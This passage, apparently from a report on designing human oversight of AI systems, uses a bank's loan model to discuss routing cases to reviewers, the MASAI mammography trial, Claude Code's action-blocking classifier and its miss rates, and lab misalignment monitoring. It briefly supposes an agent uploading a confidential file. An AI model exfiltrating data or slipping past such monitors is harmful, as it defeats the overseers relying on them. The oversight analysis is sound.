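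The threshold falls as C, the cost of an error, rises. An overdraft error that costs €300 gives a threshold of 6.7%. A mortgage error that costs €100,000 gives one of 0.02%, so officers would read nearly every mortgage file they could improve at all. When the bank wrongly refuses a mortgage, it loses some interest, but the applicant may lose a house. If C includes only the bank's own losses, officers will get many doubtful approvals and few doubtful refusals under this rule.

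### When officers run out of time

An officer who works 140 hours a month at ten minutes a file reads 840 files, so two officers read 1,680. If 3,000 of the month's applications exceed the threshold, the bank should rank them by expected saving, (a − h) × C, and give the officers the top 1,680. If some files take longer, it should rank by expected saving per minute, because a 40-minute file takes as long as four ordinary ones.

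If the last file reviewed has an expected saving of €60, the effective threshold has risen from 0.004 to 0.012. The next file in the ranking goes unread, even though reviewing it would cost €20 and save almost €60 on average. That gap is a good reason to hire a third officer.

Waiting time complicates this further. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) analyze a setting in which a language model can either answer a query or add it to a queue for experts. Each queued query incurs a small penalty for every period it waits, and passing one on also delays those behind it. They prove that the best policy is to pass on a query only when the reliability of the model's answer is below a threshold, which falls as the queue grows.

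At the bank, an application would then get a human review on a quiet Tuesday, while an identical one would get none on the Friday before a holiday. This is efficient but hard to justify to the second applicant. If the bank finds this unacceptable, it can keep the threshold fixed and let waiting times vary instead.

### From Chow's reject option to learning to defer

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1957 work on classifiers that may decline to answer. Chow's rule, as given in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), is to reject a case when the probability of the most likely answer is no higher than one minus the cost of rejecting, with the cost of an error set at 1. With a rejection cost of 0.004, the loan system decides alone only when it gives its most likely answer a probability above 99.6%.

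Chow's rule is the routing rule with h set to zero. It includes a penalty for handing a case to a person but doesn't account for how well the person handles it.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule does not need exact probabilities. With two possible answers and a rejection cost of 0.2, it is enough to know that the probability of one answer exceeds 0.8, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. Errors near the threshold can still change the decision. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities, and cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which the rule performed poorly when the estimates were significantly wrong. This is a problem for the bank, which would have to distinguish a file with a 0.3% chance of error from one with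 a 0.5% chance.

In learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues formulated in 2018, the system trains on cases for which it has both the right answer and an expert's answer. It learns to classify cases and to recognise those on which the expert does better. In the standard version that Mou and colleagues describe, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the system. This is the routing rule with free reviews (c = 0), so a bank would still have to add the €20 cost of a review.

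Most of this research assumes that the expert's accuracy never changes. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 72% in the late morning. They therefore built a system that defers to the expert less when the expert's recent accuracy is low. Its decisions on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech were more accurate than those of standard learning to defer.

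Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, instead treat the expert's accuracy as a function of workload. Accuracy rises briefly as the expert warms up and then declines, so each case the system hands over affects the expert's accuracy on later ones. Their system learns to give the expert hard cases when the expert is performing well, while keeping the workload between a lower and an upper limit. It outperformed methods that assume constant accuracy.

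Both teams simulated their experts, although Mou and colleagues took some of their accuracy curves from real annotators. The results show how much routing could help if people tire in roughly the way the teams assumed. In lending, feedback takes months, so a bank using a method like Mou and colleagues' would also have to mix in files with known answers.

A bank also has more than one officer. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) observes that most studies pair one model with one person and learn the rule for assigning cases in advance from existing data. It studies the harder problem of learning during operation which agents are good at which tasks, while respecting each agent's long-run capacity.

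### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence on routing in real use comes from breast cancer screening. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether an AI system could decide which mammograms need the second reader. In the routing rule, a is the chance that one radiologist misreads a mammogram, and h is the chance that a pair of radiologists does.

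*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial at four sites in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on examinations scored 8 or higher. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start but were told to switch on the marks only at the end of their own reading.

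In the AI group, 7.2% of examinations had a score of 10. Another 0.7% got no score, mostly because the software failed. These went to standard reading. About 92% of the women therefore had one reader instead of two.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
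| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The number of readings fell by 44.2%, and radiologists found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with almost the same number of false positives. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. There were also 23 more in situ cancers, which have not yet invaded surrounding tissue. None of the additional in situ cancers was of the lowest grade, the kind most likely to lead to needless treatment. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an earlier interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which showed a smaller increase in detection that narrowly missed statistical significance.

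Finding more cancers doesn't prove that the single readers missed fewer dangerous ones, so the trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these cancers between screening rounds, or within two years of the last one, after screening has failed to detect them. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

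The researchers set out to show that the AI-supported procedure was at most 20% worse on this measure, and they did, though the upper end of the interval is close to that limit. They did not show that it was better. The AI-supported group had 11 fewer interval cancers, but a difference that small among more than 100,000 women could easily be chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports it as 12% fewer interval cancers, and AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026) lists reduced interval-cancer rates among its takeaways. The improvement in sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening detected, is statistically significant.

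It is unclear how much of this success is due to routing, because the AI group differed from the control group in three ways: fewer scans had a second reader, radiologists knew the risk score, and they could see the marks. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to make readers slower to recall low-risk women and quicker to recall high-risk ones. The marks may well account for most of the additional cancers detected, and routing for most of the saved work. Radiologists still used their own judgment. They were instructed to recall women in the top 1.2% of risk unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9% of them.

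MASAI is a limited guide for the bank, mainly because a radiologist still read every scan. The trial tested a choice between one reader and two, while a bank that decides most loans automatically is choosing between one reader and none. The trial also took place in one country, used one AI product and started from a low recall rate. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun to use the method.

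The researchers could also count missed cancers, because a cancer that one radiologist overlooked will usually be found later and recorded in Sweden's cancer registry. A bank has no similar record of the creditworthy applicants it wrongly refused.

### Approving an agent's actions

An AI agent may take hundreds of actions, most of them trivial. Each action's chance of error is hard to estimate, so designers choose which ones a person reviews mainly by the cost of an error, C, which depends on how far the action's effects reach and whether anyone can undo them. Suppose checking an action costs €1 of a developer's time. If a bad edit to a draft costs €2 to undo, checking is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of error by more than 50 percentage points. If a bad command could destroy €200,000 worth of records, a reduction of more than one in 200,000 is enough.

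Auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, sorts actions in this way. The agent can read and search files without a check because these actions change nothing. It can also edit files inside the project folder, since the user can review the edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions. Most other actions, such as running commands or changing files elsewhere, go to a classifier, a separate AI model that allows or blocks them. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over.

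The classifier is not a human overseer, so people in this arrangement mostly set limits in advance and handle exceptions. Whether this weakens oversight depends on how well people reviewed commands before. In a coding study for Anthropic, a research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is a strong reason to ask people less often.

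The classifier let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers had stopped six of those. Requiring people to approve everything the classifier allowed would therefore have caught about 5% of the dangerous commands it missed. Anthropic was testing its own product, and people may be more careful with their own projects than in a test environment. The company still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

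People seem to engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code users approve nearly all individual permission requests, but they reject 39% of the plans it presents. Many of the rejected plans may have been harmless and just not what the user wanted, but users do appear to have read them. Asking users to approve a plan, and after that only actions that are hard to undo, looks more promising than asking them to approve every step.

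Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how users oversaw Claude Code when they could choose for themselves. With experience, users moved from approving actions towards intervening. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

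Anthropic plausibly interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, but an interruption is not necessarily oversight. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The study did not measure how many harmful actions users failed to interrupt.

In the same study, Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A company could have a person approve all of these, which would take eight checks per thousand actions. But some harm comes from a sequence of actions. An agent that reads a confidential file and then connects to a public website has done nothing irreversible until it uploads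 the file. Anthropic's study classified actions one at a time.

Human involvement was also less common in more complex tasks, at 67% of actions compared with 87% for the simplest tasks. Agents partly compensate by asking for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. These pauses refer cases to a person based on the agent's own uncertainty, so they work only if the agent is uncertain when it should be.

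### Errors that never reach a reviewer

An AI system can give a wrong answer with high confidence. Saketos and colleagues measured confidence by having small language models answer each question 20 times and counting how many answers agreed. This measure worked well on school-level mathematics but was nearly useless on a set of medical exam questions, where accuracy hardly varied with the level of agreement below 100%. Even when all 20 answers agreed, one model was right only 79% of the time and the other 68%. Larger models will make fewer mistakes, but a bank would still have to check whether its own system's confidence is any more informative.

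Suppose the loan system wrongly refuses 100 self-employed applicants every month, each with 99.9% confidence. None of these cases goes to an officer. The officers spend the month reviewing 1,680 low-confidence files and correct a fair number of them, so they have good reason to believe that the routing works.

Learning from the reviews won't fix this, because they cover only the files that the rule selected. Saketos and colleagues describe how a learning system can get stuck this way. After a few lucky results, its estimate of its accuracy at some confidence level is too high, so it stops sending those cases to experts and never receives the feedback that would correct the estimate.

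Changing conditions can also make the system's error estimates inaccurate. When interest rates rise, files for which the system reports a 0.3% chance of error may really have a 1.5% chance. The bank keeps deciding them automatically because the reported chance is still below the threshold. The officers' accuracy can change too, which alters h.

Routing has a mixed effect on officers' skills. If 15% of the files they receive contain errors, an officer who reads 42 a day sees about six errors instead of two, which should help her stay alert. But she no longer sees ordinary applications and may lose her sense of what they look like. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns of a feedback loop in which training reinforces poor oversight. If the bank trains its routing system on officers' decisions, every file that a tired officer passed without a careful check becomes an example of a file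 that needs no attention.

### Checking the automatic stream

The most direct remedy is to have officers read a random sample of the decisions that would otherwise get no review. Officers already review 1,680 files, and the other 8,320 decisions take effect automatically. If officers also read a random sample of 300 of these, it will contain on average three or four of the wrongly refused self-employed applicants, and the chance that it contains none is below 3%. Officers should judge each file before seeing the score, and they shouldn't know which files come from the sample, or they may read less carefully the files that the system rated safe.

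Showing that the automatic stream is safe takes more work than finding a large fault. If 300 sampled files contain no errors, the bank can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.4%, the bank needs about 750 files without an error, which take 125 hours to review and cost €15,000. It could spread the reviews over several months, but would then be slower to notice a change.

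If the bank suspects errors in a particular group, it can find them with fewer reviews by sampling that group more heavily. Of the 500 self-employed applicants refused each month, 100 should have received a loan, so a sample of 50 of those refusals would contain about ten errors. The bank still needs a purely random sample to find faults that nobody suspects.

Saketos and colleagues offer a more economical method. Their algorithm uses the lowest accuracy reasonably compatible with the evidence so far, so it keeps sending cases at a given confidence level to experts until there is good evidence that the model is reliable at that level. For example, after 20 correct decisions in a row, the error rate could still be about 14%, which is far too high for the bank to stop checking. In their tests on medical questions, an approach that treated the model's confidence as accurate incurred 20 to 65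 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of their algorithm. But they assume that the model's accuracy at each confidence level stays constant. The algorithm may stop checking a level once the evidence is good enough and miss a later change, so a bank in a changing economy has to keep sampling indefinitely.

The bank can use the results to recalibrate the system, adjusting its stated probabilities to match the errors that officers find. If files with a stated error rate of 0.3% turn out to be wrong 1.5% of the time, the bank corrects the figure, and many of those files move above the threshold. If the bank has recorded which files came from the random sample, it should base the correction on those, because the files that the rule selected are unusually difficult. Recalibration does not help when the confidence score carries no information. On the medical questions, it would have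 given most cases nearly the same probability of error, so the routing rule would have had little basis for selecting some over others.

Random samples also give officers some ordinary files to practise on. Zhang and colleagues use a lower workload limit in their system to control how much work goes to people. A bank could adapt this limit as a minimum number of files per officer, to give officers the same practice.

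Applicants need protection during recalibration. The bank can set triggers in advance that widen review, for instance when a monthly sample contains more than three errors or when one group's refusal rate jumps. If the trigger concerns the self-employed, all 1,000 of their applications go to officers until someone finds the cause. Reading them takes about 167 hours, more than one officer works in a month. If routed files already fill the officers' time, the bank will have to take officers off other cases or make the self-employed wait.

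## Changing oversight from development to retirement

If the provider installs a new version of the loan system on 1 June, the files that officers checked in May only show how the old version behaved. The bank therefore has to adjust its oversight throughout the system's life. Between development and retirement, people generally gain evidence of how a system behaves but become less able to change it.

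Baum and Laux place the bank's cycle of design, operation and inspection inside the provider's longer one. In March, the bank might choose a cut-off score and decide which applications its officers will read. It might then run the system from April to June, inspect a sample of refusals in July and change the cut-off for August. The bank can correct its own settings within weeks, but it has to wait for the provider to fix a fault in the model, which may be retrained only once a year.

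### Design and testing

Before the system exists, the provider can change any part of it but has almost nothing to observe. The provider decides what the score predicts, which past loans the model learns from and which facts about an applicant the model may use. In its own design stage, the bank decides whether to buy the system, which loans to use it for and what officers will see.

Some later oversight is possible only if someone prepares for it now. For example, an analyst cannot compare refusal rates by type of employment if the system does not store each applicant's type of employment. The bank should not go ahead until it can say what counts as a wrong score, how to detect one and who may switch the system off. To find wrong refusals, it could lend small amounts to a few randomly chosen applicants just below the cut-off and see whether they repay.

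Splitting the system into parts that people can test separately also helps. A consultant interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* had customers who wanted an underwater vehicle that would complete a mission at the press of a button. He told them that this meant about 250 parts, and that they had to take each one seriously. A loan system has fewer parts, but reading a payslip, estimating income and scoring the applicant can each go wrong in a different way.

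During training and testing, the provider can see how the system behaves on past applications and can retrain it freely because no applicant is waiting for an answer. A telecoms architect in the same interviews argued that whoever builds a system should not also write its tests, since the tests will then cover what the builder did instead of what the builder should have done. The bank can follow this advice by testing the system on the bank's own files, which the provider has never seen, including difficult ones such as badly scanned payslips. If the error rate for any large group of applicants exceeds a limit agreed beforehand, the system goes back to the provider.

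### Decisions before release at AI laboratories

AI laboratories, whose models many other companies build on, sometimes make such a decision before training starts. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing to hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei runs Anthropic, which delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic did this because it had decided to require better security and alignment than it had at the time. No incident prompted the delay. The condition concerned the company's readiness because there was no model to test yet.

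*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that, as an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on improving later models.

OpenAI varies its safeguards by stage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after external release. Reaching a capability threshold can also make release harder. *Path to Astra* reports that the Astra model was the first to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which required stronger safeguards. For internal use, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several automated layers, from probes of a model's internal activity to AI investigators. People respond mostly to what these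 layers pass on.

These are the companies' own accounts, and each company sets its own standard and decides whether it has met that standard. A bank can refuse a system that its provider considers ready, but a laboratory using its own model internally has no separate customer who could refuse it. Outside evaluators with employee-like access could partly make up for this. Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators, and Amodei wants legislation to include them.

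### A trial without effect

Before the loan system influences any decision, the bank can let it score live applications while officers decide without seeing the scores. People can still change anything at this stage, and a wrong score harms nobody. They can also find problems that past data could not reveal, such as missing documents or a new payslip format.

Suppose the system and the officers disagree on 800 of a month's 10,000 applications. Another officer, who sees neither decision, rereads those files in about 133 hours and finds that the system was wrong in 450 cases and the first officer in 350. If the 450 include 100 self-employed applicants whom the system would have refused, the bank has found that fault before it caused anyone to be refused a loan. The second officer should also reread a sample of the files on which the system and the first officer agreed, since both can be wrong.

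Before the trial starts, the bank should write down its conditions for going further, because after months of work and a signed contract, almost any result can look good enough.

This kind of trial can't show how officers behave once they see the scores. It also ends too soon to show whether borrowers repay.

### Limited release

Next, the bank might use the system in two branches for loans of up to €5,000, with an officer approving every output. Wrong scores can now hurt applicants, but the loan cap limits the damage, and the bank can return to manual decisions the same day.

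In the trial, officers working alone disagreed with the system on 8% of files, and the system was wrong in 4.5% of all files. If officers who see the scores corrected exactly those errors, they would override 4.5% of outputs. If they override only 2%, they are letting through more than half of the wrong scores they would have avoided on their own, even if every override is right. The system is the same and the applicants are similar, so the most likely explanation is automation bias. The bank should not extend the release until it has dealt with this, for instance by having officers record their own decision before they see the score.

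### From approving every output to monitoring

Many of the 18 practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* in March and April 2026 expected to make this move as their confidence grew. But a bank in the study requires a human in the loop for all its AI systems.

Confidence is a poor criterion, because it also grows when nobody checks properly. A better one is a record of checked cases. Suppose the system's true error rate is p, and officers check n independent cases and find no errors. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate still compatible with it at 95% confidence, set that probability to 5%:

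(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The sample sizes of 300 and 750 files in the discussion of routing come from this formula. To show that the error rate is below 0.1%, the bank needs to check about 3,000 cases and find no errors, which takes 500 hours and costs €60,000. If officers find one error, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the bank needs to check about 4,700 cases in total.

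This is a demanding test. A system with a true error rate of exactly 0.1% would pass it only 5% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.01% would pass about 74% of the time. The bank's system gets about 5% of scores wrong overall, so it would make about 150 errors in 3,000 files. The bank can therefore stop approving outputs only for kinds of loan on which the system makes far fewer errors.

The routing threshold gives a sensible bound for each kind. For a consumer loan, where an error costs €5,000, the threshold was 0.4%, which takes 750 clean cases. For a mortgage it was 0.02%, which takes 15,000. A bank that decides 100 mortgages a month would need more than twelve years to collect them, so its officers should keep reading mortgage files. (A higher error rate can be acceptable if officers would not correct the errors anyway, but the bank would have to show that too.)

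In other fields, it is impractical to run a system long enough to prove its reliability from a clean record alone. A software architect in the interviews works on driver assistance with a target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. Showing that a system meets this target would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years of continuous driving by one car. The architect's team plans to gather evidence over four or five future software releases, but he said the field currently lacks the methods to show that the target has been met.

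### What can spoil a clean record

The formula assumes that officers check each case correctly. If they catch only 60% of wrong scores, the bank needs 5,000 clean cases instead of 3,000 for the same 0.1% bound. If they can't see a certain kind of error, such as a misread income when the payslip isn't on the screen, no number of clean cases can rule it out. The bank should therefore leave ordinary approvals out of the record and count only checks by officers who have the original documents and have not seen the score.

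The cases must also be independent. Suppose applications come in groups of ten that share an employer and a payslip format, and the system reads all ten correctly or none. Then 3,000 files provide only as much evidence as 300 independent cases, and the bound is 1%.

The bank should also decide in advance how many cases it will check and count all of them, rather than start counting again after every failure. A system with a true error rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of handling 3,000 cases without an error, but over twelve separate runs of that length, the chance that at least one is error-free is about 46%.

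Even a sound record for the system doesn't show how well the person assigned to it will monitor it. Baum and Laux argue that moving from approval to monitoring can make effective oversight harder, because the overseer has to stay vigilant without the engagement of taking part in each decision. So the bank should have its risk analyst monitor for a few months while officers still approve everything. If officers find a fault in April that the analyst notices only in July, the bank isn't ready to rely on the analyst. When it relaxes approval, it can have officers read a random fifth of the files for a while before reducing that share.

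### Routine use

In routine use, the bank can still change its cut-off, its routing rule and its limits, and it can now see repayments and complaints. This feedback is more useful the faster it arrives. A developer of airline crew-planning software in the interviews found AI most valuable in real-time recovery from disruptions, where feedback takes seconds, and least valuable in monthly planning, where it takes weeks. Feedback on loans takes even longer, so for at least the first year the bank has to rely mainly on rereading files.

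The provider may see problems that no single bank can. If a fault causes each of twenty banks to wrongly refuse two farmers a month, no bank is likely to notice, but a provider that receives all their overrides and complaints has forty cases a month to examine. The contract should require the banks to send the provider these records.

The bank should require much less evidence to tighten oversight than to loosen it. Suppose the analyst suspects a fault affecting self-employed applicants. Sending all 1,000 of their monthly applications to officers costs €20,000. If the fault is real, it causes 100 wrong refusals at €5,000 each, or €500,000 in total. Officers who catch 60% of them prevent €300,000 of that loss. Leaving aside needless objections, the extra review is worth its cost if the chance of a fault is above about 7%.

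### Updates and new applicants

An update gives people another chance to change the model, but it also makes the evidence they have already collected less useful. The underwater vehicle consultant described how engineers extended a vehicle's autonomy without first repeating its controlled tests. In a test, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its fail-safe.

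After each update, the bank can find out how much of the old version's record still applies by running both versions on the same month's applications and comparing their decisions. Suppose they differ on 200 of 10,000 files. The new version makes the same mistakes as the old one on the other 9,800, so the old record still applies to those files but not to the 200. If the old error rate was at most 0.1% and the new version got every changed decision wrong, its error rate could be as high as 2.1%. Officers can read all 200 files in about 33 hours to find out how many of the changed decisions are wrong.

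A change in the mix of applicants weakens the record even if the model stays the same. Suppose 10% of the 3,000 clean cases came from self-employed applicants. The record then contains only 300 cases for them, so up to 1% of their scores could be wrong. If the bank takes over a lender with mostly self-employed customers, that 1% is the relevant figure. Lowering the cut-off has a similar effect, because the bank has no repayment history for the kind of applicants it used to refuse.

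Medical device regulation offers a working model for overseeing updates. In the United States, manufacturers of AI-enabled devices can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes changes before they are made. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out what the medical-device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recommends including. Vecchione's summary, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists three parts: the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. Manufacturers with a plan can avoid a new marketing submission for each significant change, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*. The guidance is not legally enforceable, as the law firm Knobbe Martens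 points out.

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) sets limits in advance on changes to a system, rather than on its decisions. People judge a range of updates once, together with the tests each update must pass. The idea is spreading. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of medical device regulators has finalised a document on how agencies may adopt these plans.

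The bank and its provider could agree on a similar plan by contract. It might let the provider retrain the model every quarter on new repayment data, using the same facts about applicants. Before each release, officers would read every changed decision, and no group's refusal rate could rise by more than one percentage point. The new version would start in one branch, and the bank would keep the old version ready as a fallback. A new data source, such as applicants' phone records, would fall outside the plan and need a new trial.

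A weakness of this kind of plan is that permitted changes can add up. If six updates each raise the refusal rate for the self-employed by one percentage point, each can pass even though the total rise is six points. The bank should therefore also compare every new version with the one it originally tested.

### Retirement

Once the bank switches the system off, people can no longer improve it, but they can still correct individual decisions, since some mortgages have decades left to run. They also have years of repayments and complaints to learn from. If these reveal an old fault, the bank can look for other customers it affected.

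After a bank retires an AI system for loan decisions, it still needs the final version of the model, the data behind each decision and a person responsible for complaints. Its contract should secure access to the model even if the provider withdraws the product. The bank also has to find out which other systems still use the old scores. A credit-card system that sets spending limits from them, for example, would continue to do so long after the loan system is gone.

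Retiring the system also takes staff. The bank would need about twelve officers to decide 10,000 applications a month by hand, and it may have kept only two. In that case, its board has the authority to switch the system off but can't do so without closing the loan business. Long before retirement, the bank should check whether it has enough officers, for example by processing one day's applications by hand every few months. It should retire the system only when a replacement has passed its own trial or enough trained officers are available.

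### The loan system from start to finish

The table combines these choices with the real-time, systemic and compliance layers. The numbers are illustrative, and the law may require more at some stages.

| Stage | Layer | Form of oversight | Tighten or go back if | Loosen or move on if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Compliance, with the board | Human-in-command; limits set in advance | Nobody can say how the bank would detect wrong refusals | The bank has settled the purpose, limits, records and power to switch off in writing |
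| Training and testing | Systemic, with the provider | Checks on past files, including the bank's own | Any large group's error rate exceeds the agreed limit | The system passes on files the provider has never seen |
| Trial without effect | Real-time and systemic | Officers decide without scores; another officer rereads disagreements | The system's errors cluster in one group | The system meets the conditions set before the trial |
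| Limited release | Real-time and systemic | Approval of every output; €5,000 cap | Officers override far fewer outputs than the trial's error rate implies | Blind checks find no errors in 750 files of one loan type, and the analyst has shown that monitoring works |
| Routine use | All three | Approval of mortgages and routed files; monitoring by group; later review of 300 random files a month | The sample contains more than three errors, or a group's refusal rate rises by five points | Another loan type earns its own clean record |
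| Update or new applicants | Systemic and compliance | Limits on permitted changes; officers read every changed decision | The change falls outside the plan, or refusals drift from the originally tested version | The new version passes the plan's tests and a release in one branch |
| Retirement | Compliance and real-time | Human-in-command; later review of old decisions | Complaints or defaults reveal an old fault | Customers have repaid the last loans and the time for complaints has passed |

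## What the EU AI Act requires and leaves open

Even if the bank's plan for its loan system is well designed, it may fall short of what the law requires or go well beyond it. Article 14 of the AI Act, Europe's main rule on human oversight, sets an aim and lists abilities that overseers need. It does not list approved designs, and it leaves much of the choice between approval, monitoring and later review to the provider and the deployer.

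### Which systems, and from when

The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk: banned uses, high-risk uses, limited-risk uses and everything else. Article 14, on human oversight, applies only to high-risk systems. For limited-risk systems, the main duty is to inform people, for example by telling them they are talking to a chatbot. Most AI systems fall into the last level, and the Act does not require anyone to oversee them.

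At the bank, AI that scores a private person's creditworthiness is high-risk, whether the person wants a €300 overdraft or a mortgage. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include scoring companies, and it expressly exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Article 14's human oversight requirements therefore do not cover a fraud detector, even though wrongly freezing a customer's account can do more harm than refusing an overdraft.

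Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class. According to a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, this is because human involvement changes neither the system's purpose nor its area of use. The rule avoids the circularity described earlier, in which good oversight lowers a system's rating. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* mentions an exemption for some listed systems, but only if they do not profile people. A credit score is a profile of someone's finances, so the loan system could hardly qualify.

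The Act's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the Annex III uses. The Omnibus formally postponed only Articles 6 to 27, which do not include the duty to report serious incidents. But that duty concerns high-risk systems, and no system can be classified as high-risk under the Act until its classification rules apply. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the same two dates for the reporting duty.

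If a provider first sells a system before the relevant date, the high-risk duties apply only once its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the software company sells its loan system to one bank on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model to other private banks for years without meeting Article 14. This gives providers a reason to keep an old design, even when a new one would wrongly refuse fewer applicants. It is unclear whether retraining a model every quarter counts as a significant design change. The rest of this section assumes that the bank's system first goes on sale in 2028.

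### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14(1), in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". Providers do the design work earlier, but the oversight takes place during use, so Article 14 does not govern whether the bank should buy a loan system or who handles complaints about old loans after the bank has switched the system off.

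Under the second paragraph, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. These include risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and particularly risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements. Because oversight is partly a backstop, a provider whose system misreads payslips should first improve its accuracy, and cannot simply tell officers to watch for mistakes.

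The third paragraph is the closest the Act comes to a rule on combining oversight measures. It says the measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build measures into the system, such as a lending cap or a screen that shows the payslip next to the income figure, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a second reading of refused mortgages, or do both. The provider has to identify the measures before the system goes on the market, so the bank does not start with a free choice. Under Article 26, the bank can decide how to organise its own staff to carry out the measures that the provider has specified.

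This paragraph does not rank approval above monitoring or set hours of review according to risk. The three factors can also conflict. For example, the system makes overdraft decisions alone, though they carry little risk, while an officer makes mortgage decisions, which carry a great deal of risk.

Under the fourth paragraph, the provider must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

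- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a safe halt, with a stop button or something similar

A loan officer can interpret and override a score, but she is badly placed to notice anomalies, and the bank may not want her to halt all lending by herself. The risk analyst is in the opposite position. The Act refers to overseers in the plural and qualifies the list with "as appropriate", so the bank can reasonably argue that it may divide the five abilities among its layers of oversight. But the Act could also be read more strictly, as requiring every overseer to have all five.

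The list sets no limit on how many errors overseers may miss. A bank whose officers miss half the wrong scores could argue that the officers have every ability the Act requires. A regulator could reply that the first paragraph requires them to oversee the system "effectively", and that people who miss that many errors are not doing so.

### Awareness of automation bias

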